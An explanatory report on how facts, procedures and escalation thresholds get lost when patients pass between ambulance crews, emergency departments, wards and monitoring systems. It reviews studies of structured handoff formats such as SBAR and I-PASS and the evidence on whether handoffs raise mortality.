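# Information loss and unclear escalation rules in handoffs between teams and automated systems

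## What is a handoff, and what has to cross it?

A handoff is the transfer of a task, and of responsibility for it, from one person, team or system to another. A nurse going off shift passes patients to the next nurse, an ambulance crew passes an injured driver to an emergency department, and software that cannot finish a job passes it to a human operator. British and Australian writers usually call this a "handover".

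Medicine has the most developed definitions. *Tool: Handoff*, a teaching page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a handoff as a standardized way of passing on information together with authority and responsibility for a patient. A doctor who tells a colleague about a patient but stays responsible for the patient's care has not made a handoff. The sender stays accountable until the receiver acknowledges and accepts the handoff. AHRQ stresses this for electronic handoffs, where the sender cannot assume that anyone has read the message.

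In *HAND ME AN ISOBAR*, a study of shift changes at a hospital in Hobart, Tasmania, Yee, Wong and Turner (2009) acknowledge that people still disagree about whether accountability for a patient can pass during a handoff at all. They accept that staff sometimes cannot state the transfer explicitly.

What triggers a handoff also matters. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of handoff protocols, distinguishes handoffs within a hospital unit from handoffs between units. Within a unit, the trigger is the end of a shift, and the patient continues to receive the same kind of care. Between units, the trigger is a change in the patient's illness, and the receiving team is entirely new and works differently. Such a team is more likely to need instructions on how to do things as well as information about the current situation.

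Four things have to get across:

- Task state, meaning the facts at the moment of transfer, such as a blood pressure or a drug already given.
- Procedural knowledge, meaning what to do next, how to do it and on whose authority.
- Responsibility, meaning who now answers for the task.
- The conditions for escalating or stopping, meaning the events that should make the receiver call for help or give up the current plan.

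AHRQ gives an example that contains all four. A doctor going off shift tells the night doctor that a patient is unstable and why the patient came in (task state). The patient needs a breathing treatment every two hours and a blood gas test after each one (procedural knowledge). The two doctors discuss what to do if the results change, including standing orders that let nurses raise the oxygen (conditions). The night doctor can then repeat the plan back and ask questions, and takes on the patient by accepting the plan (responsibility).

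The first two items differ in kind, as a recent experiment shows. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students play a video game whose map loosely resembled a hospital floor. Each player had ten minutes to bring items and messages to five patients, which was too little time to finish, and then five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. On average, 56 percent of the clauses in a report described the current state, and 35 percent gave strategic knowledge (what to do first, what depends on what, and which dead ends to avoid). The share of strategic knowledge ranged from zero to 66 percent across players. Experienced nurses writing for each other might well give less advice than novices writing for a novice. But the game's log recorded every change of room and every delivery without any dialogue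 or any record of what the player intended, so a successor who had the complete log would still have lacked the advice.

### One patient, three transfers

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman with chronic lung disease develops a chest infection. An ambulance crew brings her to an emergency department, which later moves her to a ward. A nurse there connects her to a monitor that tracks her vital signs and sends alarms to the nurses' phones. At each transfer, a fact, a procedure and a threshold could go missing.

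| Transfer | Fact | Procedure | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulance crew to emergency department | Her systolic blood pressure was 84 at home, before the crew gave fluid. It is 108 on arrival. | She needs a mask that delivers a fixed, low concentration of oxygen, because too much makes her retain carbon dioxide. | If the pressure falls below 90 again, a senior doctor must see her at once. |
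| Emergency department to ward | She had her first dose of antibiotic at 14:10. | After 20:00 the ward reaches the intensive care team through the switchboard. | If the 18:00 blood test shows a pH below 7.35 with raised carbon dioxide, oxygen by mask has failed and she moves to a unit that can support her breathing. |
| Ward nurse to monitor | She is on extra oxygen, which the monitor cannot detect. | From 20:00 alarms must go to the night nurse's phone. | The low-oxygen alarm should sound below 88 percent, not at the factory setting of 94. |

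The receiver cannot see any of these gaps. A pressure of 108 looks reassuring to a doctor who was never told about the 84. A nurse who does not know about the mask may turn up the oxygen to help the patient. If the alarm stays set at 94, it will sound all evening even though her reading is where it should be.

### Situation awareness and common ground

The receiver needs to build situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the woman with the chest infection, perception is reading 108 on the screen, comprehension is realizing that the fluid is holding her pressure up, and projection is expecting her pressure to drop again within the hour.

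Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital* and use these levels to explain how emergency teams coordinate. A crew member who misses a radio call has failed at perception. Failures of comprehension are harder to catch, because two people may notice the same signs, understand them differently and find out only when their actions clash. Team members need enough knowledge for their own roles, but they need the same knowledge only when several roles depend on it.

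*‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a 2026 review, notes that theorists disagree about whether situation awareness is a state of mind or a process. The difference matters in a handoff because a sender can write down at least part of a state, but the receiver has to start a process afresh.

Failures at these levels are common in incident reports. For *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (2016), Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues had two experts classify reports from an anonymous German database. The experts found situation awareness errors in 81.5 percent of the cases: 38 percent at perception, 31.5 percent at comprehension and 12 percent at projection. This split is rough because the experts counted only the most basic error when related errors occurred at several levels, which favors perception, and they agreed about the level in only two thirds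 of cases on first reading. Staff had also chosen which incidents to report.

Two of the cases show that a handoff can fail to pass on different kinds of information. In one, an anesthesiologist took over a patient partway through a procedure after what he considered a detailed handoff. When he replaced an empty infusion bag, the flow pushed concentrated adrenaline from the extension lines into the patient, whose systolic pressure rose to 250. Either nobody had told him about the adrenaline or he had forgotten it. In the other case, intensive care staff received a patient attached to an unfamiliar type of syringe pump and accidentally gave a large dose. Schulz and colleagues judged that the task state was available, including the drug, the rate and the reason for it. The handoff had not passed on how to work the pump.

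Senders leave things out partly because they can't say everything, so they have to guess what the receiver already knows. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used the term common ground for the information that both sides know and know they share, and Bishop and colleagues apply it to handoffs. When the two sides share a lot of common ground, a handoff can be very short. An air traffic controller can give a colleague the runway in use and the barometric pressure, and rely on the colleague's training for what follows from them. Being this brief is dangerous when the receiver is a stranger who may not have the same knowledge. For example, a paramedic may not mention a special mask because the department's regular nurses all know about it, but a temporary nurse who doesn't know may take the patient.

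In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) simulated a Friday-evening handoff with 30 doctors in Geneva. The supervisors' handoffs were no more complete than the residents', possibly, the paper suggests, because experienced doctors leave more unsaid. Read-back, in which the receiver restates what the sender said, can help the sender notice a wrong guess. All 30 doctors asked questions when they received patients, but only one restated what she had heard, and she did so for only one patient.

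### Escalation rules and abort thresholds

An escalation rule says when a case must go to someone with more skill or authority. A complete rule has five parts: a trigger, a recipient, a time limit, an action to take in the meantime, and a fallback if nobody answers. For the invented patient, the rule might be that if her systolic pressure falls below 90, the nurse calls the senior doctor on duty, who must reach the bedside within ten minutes. Meanwhile, the nurse starts the fluid already prescribed and measures the pressure every two minutes. If the doctor has not answered after two calls, the nurse calls the hospital's emergency team.

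The crew's version, that a senior doctor must see her at once, has a trigger and a rough recipient, but the receiver has to make up the rest. Even good examples tend to be incomplete in this way. In the night-shift handoff that AHRQ describes, nurses have standing orders for when to raise the oxygen, but AHRQ does not mention a level at which they should stop and get a doctor.

The fallback is easy to forget because it matters only when something else has already gone wrong. In one report in the German database, a doctor on the resuscitation team does not hear the emergency pager over the noise of intensive care and the constant phone calls, and after a certain time the pager switches itself off. The trigger has worked and the message has gone to the right person, but without a fallback nothing more happens. Many hospitals now base the trigger on an early warning score, which adds up points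 for abnormal vital signs, but the score supplies only that part of the rule.

An abort threshold ends the original plan, whereas escalation brings in help and the plan may continue until it arrives. When the woman's blood test shows a pH below 7.35 with raised carbon dioxide, the ward stops treating her with oxygen by mask and moves her. The rule therefore has to name the plan that takes over and the person who may order the switch. A nurse who mistakes the abort threshold for an escalation threshold will phone a doctor and leave the mask on while waiting, perhaps for an hour. Some events call for both responses, in which case the handoff should state both.

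### SBAR, ISOBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals try to prevent omissions with structured handoffs, which present information in a fixed order. The best known is SBAR, developed at the US health provider Kaiser Permanente. In AHRQ's *Tool: SBAR*, the R covers what the sender recommends or requests, and by when, so the format suits a nurse phoning a doctor about a patient who is getting worse.

Western Australia's country health service adapted SBAR for a region of 2.5 million square kilometers that transfers about 10,000 patients a year to large hospitals. *iSoBAR* (Porteous, Stewart-Wynne and colleagues, 2009) describes the changes. The team added identification, because staff at the two ends often do not know each other, and observations, to give a factual baseline. It replaced "assessment" with "agreed plan" and "recommendation" with "read back" to reinforce the transfer of accountability. WA Health's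 *Clinical handover* now makes iSoBAR the standard structure for all clinical handoffs in the state. Also in 2009, the Hobart group published its own ISOBAR, in which some of the letters have different meanings, so two hospitals could both report using ISOBAR while prompting their staff for different information.

I-PASS came out of a pilot study at Boston Children's Hospital. Its project leader recalls in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Amy J. Starmer, MD, MPH* (2016) that the pilot used a longer mnemonic, SIGNOUT, and that residents could not remember what all the letters meant.

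| Format | Letters | Slot for "if this happens, do that" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SBAR | Situation, Background, Assessment, Recommendation or Request | None |
| iSoBAR (Western Australia) | Identify, Situation, Observations, Background, Agreed plan, Read back | None of its own; a condition can go into the agreed plan |
| ISOBAR (Hobart) | Identification, Situation and status, Observations, Background and history, Action with agreed plan and accountability, Responsibility and risk management | Partly: the O includes a call to the medical emergency team if indicated |
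| I-PASS | Illness severity, Patient summary, Action list, Situation awareness (with plans for what might go wrong), Synthesis (the receiver sums up) | Yes, the first S |

A sender can still put a condition into SBAR, but I-PASS has a letter that prompts for one. One of AHRQ's sample phrases for the "recommendation" part of SBAR is a request that a patient come back if new symptoms appear. The action list in AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* also includes timelines and ownership, which are two more parts of an escalation rule. None of the four formats has a letter for what to do when nobody answers, or for an abort threshold as distinct from a call for help. AHRQ's review rated the evidence that I-PASS improves patient outcomes as moderate and the evidence for SBAR as low.

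Doctors often leave out contingencies when nothing prompts them to include them. In the Geneva simulation, 30 doctors, only two of whom had any training in handoffs, gave 177 handoffs, and 54 percent of these contained no statement such as "if the patient develops fever, then…". Some of these omissions were harmless, because the senior doctors who set the standard wanted no contingency for three of the eight invented patients. But they did want one for three others, and only 27 to 36 percent of the handoffs for those patients included it.

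### Directions of transfer

All four formats assume two people who can talk to each other. The invented patient also passes between people and machines, and what can go wrong depends on whether the handoff is from a person to a machine or from a machine to a person.

When one team hands off to another, as an ambulance crew does to an emergency department, people on both sides can ask questions, repeat information back and notice when someone looks confused. The crew can also say that the patient is now the department's responsibility and hear the staff agree.

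When a person hands off to a machine, as when the nurse sets up the monitor, the two have no common ground to draw on. The monitor works from the settings and data that staff enter, and it cannot ask why a woman with a lung infection has an alarm limit of 94. An AI agent that works in ordinary language can ask questions and restate its instructions, so read-back is at least possible. The nurse hands the task of watching the patient to the monitor but remains responsible for the patient.

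Automated systems usually send people short messages, such as a phone alert that reads "oxygen 86 percent". The alert supports perception, but a nurse who may have been at another bed for half an hour still has to work out what the reading means (comprehension) and what is likely to happen next (projection). According to research that Hou and colleagues review, people who only watch an automated system detect its failures more slowly than people who do the work themselves. They also struggle to interpret a system whose reasoning they cannot see.

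When one machine hands off to another, as when the emergency department's record system sends data to the ward's, only the information that both systems have a field for transfers exactly. The remark about the 84 at home may have no field, and nobody is there to notice that it is missing. The receiving system's acknowledgment confirms only that the data arrived, so somebody on the ward still has to accept the patient.

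## How much information is lost when patients change hands?

Ambulance crews bringing a patient to hospital often leave out about half of the facts that researchers consider relevant, and hospital staff write down roughly two thirds to three quarters of what the crews say. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies took place in different hospitals and used different lists of facts. The studies agree more closely on which facts go missing. The suspected diagnosis and the story of the accident usually get across, while vital signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate often do not.

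### From ambulance to emergency department

The most useful count comes from a US trauma center, because it separates facts that crews never said from facts that they said but staff did not record. Researchers watched films of 96 handoffs and checked for 16 facts that affect a trauma patient's outcome, such as how the injury happened and whether blood pressure was low before arrival. They marked each fact that the crew said aloud, and two doctors then looked for the same facts in the trauma team's notes. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, crews stated 473 of the 1,536 possible data points (16 for each of 96 patients), or 31 percent. But 483 of the unstated points did not apply to the patient, which leaves 1,053 that did. For example, a crew cannot report the death of another occupant if the patient was not in a vehicle.

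| What happened to the fact | Data points | Share of the 1,053 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The crew never said it | 580 | 55% |
| The crew said it, but it is not in the team's notes | 144 | 14% |
| The crew said it and the team recorded it | 329 | 31% |

So about four times as many facts were lost because nobody said them as because nobody wrote them down. Some of the 580 may be facts the crew did not know or had good reason to skip.

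Across all patients, teams recorded 329 of the 473 facts the crews stated, or 69.6 percent. In their conclusion, the researchers instead quote 72.9 percent, the average of the individual patients' shares. This average is higher because teams tended to record a smaller share when the crew had said more. Teams recorded vital signs much less often, noting low blood pressure in 10 of the 28 cases where the crew mentioned it and the pulse in 13 of 49. A gap in the notes doesn't prove that nobody heard, because the team may have acted on the number at once or written down a new reading instead.

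The measured loss also depends on whose notes the researchers check. *Assessing clinical handover between paramedics and the trauma team* (2010) compares recordings of handoffs for 25 randomly chosen patients in Melbourne with the written records. The trauma team wrote down 171 of 228 items from the crews' pre-hospital reports (75 percent) and 335 of 498 items from the handoffs in the hospital (67 percent). But the paramedics later put much of the same information into their own notes, and only 59 items, or 9 percent, appeared in neither record. A doctor who reads both sets of notes misses far less than one who has only the team's, but the paramedics' notes often arrive late. Seven times, the written record disagreed with what the crew had said, once about a patient's allergies.

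*Usage of documented pre-hospital observations in secondary care* (Knutsen and Fredriksen, 2013), a study from northern Norway, counted only abnormal findings and treatments given, to exclude irrelevant facts. It checked whether these items, which ambulance crews had written on their forms, appeared in the hospital doctor's admission note. For patients who came by ground ambulance, the paper reports that 317 of 1,058 items did, or 30 percent, but the rows of its table add up to 1,158 items, which would make the share 27 percent. Drugs given by the crew reached the note in 61 percent of cases, but abnormal breathing rates did in only 12 percent. The hospital's doctors had rated breathing rate the most important of the eight items in the study, although only 29 of the 64 doctors answered that survey.

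Ehlers, Seidel and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Observational Multisite Study of Handover in the Emergency Department*, looked only at what crews said. Observers with a checklist attended 721 handoffs in three German emergency departments. Crews named a suspected diagnosis in 95.7 percent of them, described the emergency in 90.4 percent, gave the time it began in 37.7 percent and mentioned allergies in 17 percent. They reported breathing rate in 12.8 percent and blood pressure in 44.7 percent, though the counts imply that the blood pressure figure covers only about 650 patients, probably those whose pressure the crew had measured. Crews reported vital signs more often for patients who went to the resuscitation room, so they may have left out numbers that looked unremarkable. Leaving those out is reasonable for one handoff, but the next team then has nothing to compare a later reading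 against.

These counts don't measure whether the gaps harm patients. *The quality of pre-announcement communication and the accuracy of estimated arrival time* reports that calls ahead to the hospital often lacked vital signs, but finds no link between missing information and complications or deaths.

### From one doctor to the next

Handoffs between doctors who share a workplace and a vocabulary may be no more complete. In the Geneva simulation, three senior doctors had agreed on what the night doctor needed to be told in each handoff. Huber and colleagues found that the 30 participants conveyed 51.9 percent of that content on average, with a range of 16 to 68 percent. Only 37.2 percent of what the participants said was on the seniors' list.

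Both figures depend heavily on the list the three seniors drew up, and another panel might well have produced a rather different one. Huber and colleagues cite earlier work in which a group's consensus differed from individual experts' answers by 59 percent.

In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) compared the sender with the receiver rather than using a panel. They asked pediatric interns in Chicago who had just handed over their patients to predict what the next intern would name as the most important information about each patient, then asked the next intern. Across 72 patients, senders failed to convey the most important item 60 percent of the time, although they believed they had conveyed it. The receivers may have heard some of these items and not ranked them as important, but that is still a failure, because these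 were the items the sender most wanted them to act on.

Chang and colleagues counted 65 percent of to-do items and 69 percent of items about what to expect as effectively communicated, compared with 38 percent of purely factual items. Both sides still rated the handoffs highly, so asking staff how well a handoff went is a poor way to measure information loss.

### How facts go missing

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians about the whole chain from the emergency call to the hospital, and 19 described a pattern like the children's game of telephone. The interviews help explain the counts, but they can't show how often each failure happens, and they give only the crews' side.

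Information is first lost before the ambulance crew sees the patient. Callers may be panicking or confused, and the dispatcher has to fit what they say into a category. One clinician said that the local system labeled any injury, from a hurt toe to an amputation, as "injury major". The same clinician had repeatedly gone to calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. The dispatcher's notes can restore some detail, but they sometimes conflict with what the crew hears over the radio. Another crew heard over the radio that a patient was unresponsive and seconds later read that the patient was having seizures. Crews also miss words on the radio when the audio is poor, the dispatcher talks fast or the ambulance drives under a bridge.

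During the journey, the crew must continue treatment while remembering much of the story that is recorded nowhere else, including how they found the patient, why someone called and what they have done so far. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and recalled less of the case. *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians, notes that their pocket guidebooks contain handoff mnemonics but no boxes for the patient's details.

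The German handoffs took only 71 seconds on average, enough for about 180 words at an ordinary speaking pace. In Geneva, the doctors who took longer also covered more of the seniors' list. Excluding the two most extreme participants, one of whom spent half an hour on six patients, weakened this relationship among the residents. More time probably helps, but it would not by itself stop doctors from spending it on unnecessary details.

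Interruptions make a short handoff worse, although it is hard to say by how much. Emergency doctors constantly switch between patients, according to *Diagnostic Safety Across Transitions of Care Throughout the Healthcare System*, a brief for AHRQ by Santhosh, Cornell and colleagues (2023). A doctor who hears a blood pressure and then turns to another patient has to remember the number until they can write it down. Words such as "car crash" are easier to remember than "84 over 50", which may partly explain why numbers are recorded so poorly in the notes.

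Some receivers stop listening partway through a report or don't listen at all. A paramedic told Hou and colleagues that hospital staff's rapport with a crew affects how seriously they take its report, and that they sometimes send the patient to the waiting room as soon as the crew walks in. The paramedic also said that a badly organized report can fail to convey how serious the case is. In the Scottish survey, only 41 percent of respondents said they often or always got an immediate acknowledgment, and 84 percent had to repeat information at least sometimes.

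The sender's status may matter too. In Norway, 44 percent of the items from helicopter crews, which included a doctor, reached the admission note, compared with 27 to 30 percent from ground ambulances. The hospital doctors also said they gave more weight to the helicopter crews' observations. But the helicopter patients may have been sicker, and a doctor's report may be easier for another doctor to use.

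Written reports could make up for much of this if they arrived in time. In Pennsylvania, crews leave a short transfer form at the hospital and have up to 72 hours to file the full report. Lubin and Shah (2022), in *An Incomplete Medical Record*, looked at 342 transports by one ambulance service and found no transfer form in the hospital chart for 142 of them. Among the 200 patients who had a form, it included a third blood pressure reading for 60, while the later report included one for 136. The treating doctor therefore often has a reading or two but not the trend. Both documents left the patient's main complaint blank in 72 percent of cases, and those were the only cases in which they matched on it.

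Paperwork can also be late when patients return from the emergency department. After two patients came back to an English mental health unit for older people with neither a handoff nor a letter, Elliott (2025), in *Transfer of Care*, audited 20 emergency department visits by the unit's patients. Only seven patients returned with a documented handoff. The letters that arrived more than 48 hours later included requests for treatment that the unit could have started sooner.

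Even a prompt report may go unread, because ambulance and hospital computers often cannot exchange data. In *The work system of prehospital medication administration*, ambulance crews had an electronic record that did not connect to the emergency department's system, so they had to print a report and carry it in. The Norwegian hospital scanned the crews' handwritten forms into its records as images, and its doctors rated the scans as less useful than the paper originals. Britain has a common format, the PRSB's *Ambulance Handover to Emergency Care Standard*, which defines what an ambulance should send to the emergency department at or just before the patient's arrival. The standard also requires the emergency department to have a compatible system, according to the NHS Standards Directory's *Ambulance handover to emergency care*.

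### Diagnostic momentum

A handoff can also make a diagnosis seem more certain than it is. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnostic label gains acceptance as it moves through the health system even though the evidence for it is still incomplete. Emergency doctors need working labels because they have to start treatment before all the results are in, but problems arise when they pass on a label without saying how uncertain it is.

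Suppose the woman with the chest infection from the earlier example is more breathless than her X-ray would explain. The emergency doctor has not ruled out a blood clot in the lung, and tells the ward "probably a chest infection, clot not excluded". The ward's day nurse tells the night nurse "chest infection", and the night doctor reads the same two words in the notes. Several people now appear to agree on the diagnosis, but only the emergency doctor made a judgment, and was unsure of it.

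German crews passed on a suspected diagnosis more than twice as often as a blood pressure reading, so the receiver tends to get the conclusion without the observations that might count against it. This makes a wrong diagnosis more likely to go unnoticed. Kshatri's examples include a heart attack labelled "gastritis". A safer handoff would say that the doctor treated stomach pain and that the ward should repeat the blood test for heart damage if the pain returns. These examples are Kshatri's own illustrations, and the review does not estimate how often such mistakes happen.

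Diagnostic momentum can build even when both doctors speak carefully, because they may mean different things by the same words. Santhosh and colleagues explain that emergency doctors often work by ruling out the most dangerous possibilities. A doctor who has ruled out a burst aneurysm and a perforated bowel may feel certain that a patient with stomach pain can safely go to a ward. The ward doctor may take this certainty to mean that the cause of the pain is known, and stop looking for it. Receivers make this worse when they don't ask questions or challenge a diagnosis that seems wrong. Experts recommend that the sender state how certain the working diagnosis is. However, patients who hear a doctor discuss uncertainty may see that doctor as less competent.

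The best large-scale evidence that an early label sways later doctors is only suggestive. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on a US study of patients with known heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. When the stated reason for the visit mentioned heart failure, doctors were a third less likely to test for a blood clot in the lung. Yet equal shares of patients with and without that label were found to have a clot within 30 days, as one would expect if the label had led doctors to delay testing. JournalFeed, a review service for emergency doctors, objects that staff probably did not attach the label at random and that the two groups had different medical histories. Some of the tests the study counted also have other uses. These objections are fair, but they don't explain why clots were equally common in both groups.

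Experiments can rule out such differences between patients, but they use invented cases. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 58 medical students diagnosed written cases, some of which contained a prominent but misleading finding. Students should have taken longer over those cases if the finding caused errors by making them weigh more possibilities, and less time if it made them stop too early. The researchers concluded that stopping too early caused the errors.

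Handoffs can also pass on the sender's attitudes toward a patient. *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* compared handoffs with and without biased remarks about the patient. Of the listeners' summaries of what mattered, 53 percent included bias after biased handoffs, compared with 14 percent after neutral ones. Listeners who had picked up the bias also recalled the clinical facts less accurately (85 percent against 93 percent). This second comparison is weaker because the researchers could assign the wording of a handoff but not which listeners picked up the bias.

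### Losses over several handoffs

A patient's information may pass from the caller to the dispatcher, then to the ambulance crew, the emergency department and the ward. That makes four transfers. If each one keeps 90 percent of what reaches it, the share that survives all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66 percent.

At 70 percent, close to the share of spoken facts that the US trauma teams recorded, only 24 percent would remain. Calculations like this show how small losses add up, but they are a poor estimate of what the ward staff know.

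These estimates apply the rate from a single transfer to all the others, but none of the studies above followed the same facts through four transfers, and the facts that survive the first are probably more likely to survive later ones. Suppose that half of the facts are sturdy, like the cause of an accident, and have a 99 percent chance of getting through any transfer. The other half are fragile, like a pulse rate, and have an 81 percent chance. On average, 90 percent of the facts survive the first transfer. After four transfers, 96 percent of the sturdy facts remain but only 43 percent of the fragile ones, or 70 percent overall. That is slightly more than the 66 percent that would remain if every fact had a 90 percent chance at each transfer, but the overall figure doesn't show how many of the vital signs are lost.

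Losses also cluster by patient. Staff may miss most of the report from a crew that arrives during a rush, then hear the next crew's report in full. Two hospitals that both retain an average of 66 percent of the facts can therefore need different remedies, if one loses a third of the facts about every patient and the other loses little about most patients but nearly everything about a few.

The calculation also leaves out the information that staff recover after a handoff. Emergency staff asked follow-up questions in 74.5 percent of the German handoffs. In *Understanding the Information Needs and Context of Trauma Handoffs*, receivers asked them in 40 of 50 filmed cases, most often about timing, such as when the crew had given a drug. Staff also examine the patient, call the family and read the crew's report when it arrives. If they recover half of what each transfer loses, each transfer in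 effect keeps 95 percent of the information, and 81 percent remains after all four. By then the ward will usually have test results that nobody had at the start, so its staff may know more about the patient than the caller did.

Recovering lost information depends on someone noticing the gap and having somewhere to look. Written records are not always reliable. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) studied 200 handoffs between hospital nurses and found documentation missing from nearly half of the patients' files. Some facts also can't be collected again. A nurse can take a new blood pressure reading, but it won't show that the pressure was 84 before the ambulance crew gave fluid.

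## Do handoffs harm patients, and does structuring them help?

Handoffs lose a lot of information, but it is much harder to show that this harms patients. Large studies of hospital records in Ontario link a change of anesthesiologist during surgery to more deaths. A German trial that assigned the change at random found no harm, and a study of emergency departments in Québec was inconclusive. The evidence that structured handoffs help is more consistent, but most of it comes from comparing hospitals before and after a training program with many parts.

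### Deaths after a handoff

Anesthesia is a good setting for studying whether handoffs harm patients, because an unconscious patient can't fill in anything the outgoing anesthesiologist forgets. In Ontario, the replacement anesthesiologist also submits a special billing code, so researchers can find the handoffs years later. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this code to find 1,926 complete handoffs, in which the first anesthesiologist did not come back, among 102,156 heart surgery patients. An earlier Ontario study used the same code for 313,066 patients who had various kinds of major surgery.

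*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports on HandiCAP, a trial in 12 German centers that randomly assigned 1,817 patients with serious illnesses to keep or change anesthesiologists during surgery scheduled to last at least two hours. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in a hospital admission. About half of them involved at least one handoff between emergency doctors.

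| Study | Design | Deaths with and without a handoff | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ontario, major surgery | Records, adjusted | 5.3% and 2.7% | 1.45 (1.19 to 1.76) |
| Sun and colleagues, heart surgery | Records, adjusted | 6.9% and 2.2% | 1.89 (1.41 to 2.54) |
| HandiCAP, major surgery | Randomized trial | 2.1% and 3.4% | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.10) |
| Adadja and colleagues, emergency visits | Records, adjusted | 7.8% and 9.4% | 1.11 (0.94 to 1.30) |

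The surgical studies count deaths within 30 days, and the Québec study counts deaths in hospital. A ratio above 1 means more deaths with a handoff. The interval is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, so an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. The studies calculate their ratios in slightly different ways, but this makes little difference to the results when few patients die.

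### Confounding

Confounding makes the raw death rates misleading, because patients who are handed off differ from other patients in ways that affect their chances of survival. In Sun and colleagues' data, 63 percent of the heart operations with a handoff lasted five hours or more, compared with 33 percent of those without one. Emergencies made up 15 percent of the operations with a handoff and 5 percent of the others. Patients who have long or emergency operations die more often regardless of who gives the anesthetic.

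Sun and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the patients so that the two groups matched on age, illness, urgency, length of operation and other recorded features. After weighting, the death rate was 4.2 percent instead of 6.9 percent in the handoff group and stayed at 2.2 percent in the other group. More than half of the apparent harm was therefore due to confounding. A different method of adjustment gave a ratio of 1.50 instead of 1.89, so the size of the remaining difference depends partly on the method.

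The Ontario data do not include the reason for a handoff, so weighting can't correct for it. The link with deaths appeared only in operations that started during regular working hours, and a heart operation that starts in the morning and is still going when the shift ends may well have run into trouble. Matching patients on the length of the operation would correct for some of this, but probably not all. Handoff patients also had no significant excess of the severe complications that the study tracked, such as major strokes and new dialysis, which is odd if lost information was harming many of them.

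In a smaller US study, *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, the link between handoffs and complications disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses, the length of the operation and whether it took place in the evening or at a weekend.

In Québec, confounding worked in the opposite direction, making handoffs look protective until Adadja and colleagues adjusted for it. The most urgent triage category made up 10.1 percent of visits without a handoff but 3.1 percent of visits with one, presumably because a specialist took over those patients before the shift changed.

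Pooling the studies does not remove these problems. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 14 studies of anesthesia, 13 of them based on past records, and reported 49 percent more deaths with a handoff. This looks too high, because the adjusted ratios they list for early deaths in individual studies run from 0.80 to 1.50, and their average of 1.49 is almost at the top of that range. They may have pooled some unadjusted numbers. Three US studies in the same table, each with more than 120,000 patients, have ratios of 0.98, 1.08 and 1.09 for deaths and complications combined. If handoffs during surgery do cause harm on average, those smaller figures seem more believable than 1.49.

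### What HandiCAP can rule out

Random assignment deals with confounding because the two groups should start out about equally ill. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the HandiCAP patients who changed anesthesiologist had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of those who did not change. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 68 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients with a handoff to 19 more.

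For deaths alone, the HandiCAP trial's range is from 28 fewer per 1,000 to 2 more. The earlier Ontario study of major surgery estimated 12 more deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 5 to 20. It also estimated 58 more patients with major complications, above HandiCAP's upper limit of 41 for serious complications. The trial therefore contradicts the Ontario study, although the two defined complications differently.

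The trial's handoffs may have been safer than most. Some of the details come from a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, who presented the results, as summarized on the website of Rethinking Clinical Trials, a US research program. The trial left out operations at night and on weekends, when staff are more tired. In Germany, a supervising anesthesiologist looks after three or four operating rooms, so someone who knew the patient may have stayed in charge when the doctor in the room changed. None of the hospitals had a standard handoff protocol, but the researchers told the anesthesiologists what information to pass on, which is already a large part of a structured handoff, and let them decide how to do it.

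Unlike the doctors in the room, the supervisors also knew which patients were in the trial, according to a conference report by ESAIC, the European society for anesthesiology and intensive care. Some supervisors may have watched those patients more closely.

A handoff can also help a patient, because a rested doctor replaces a tired one and takes a fresh look at the case. Sun and colleagues cite a 1982 interview study in which the incoming anesthesiologist discovered an error, or its cause, in 29 percent of the incidents that involved a change of staff. HandiCAP measured the net effect of these discoveries and any lost information. It is the best evidence on planned daytime handoffs in a supervised team, but weak evidence on rushed handoffs in the middle of the night.

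### What an average can hide

The interval that Adadja and colleagues report is too wide to support their conclusion that hospitals should concentrate on improving other parts of emergency care. If 80 of every 1,000 patients would die without a handoff, their ratio of 1.11 would raise that to 89, with an interval from 75 to 104. The data are compatible with a small benefit, but also with 24 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which would make handoffs one of the more dangerous events in the department. Adadja and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that an 11 percent increase would matter clinically.

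The hospitals did not record handoffs, so the researchers inferred them from shift-change times. Any patients sorted into the wrong group probably made the two groups look more alike. The study also included only admitted patients, so it left out anyone sent home after a doctor lost track of a warning sign at a shift change.

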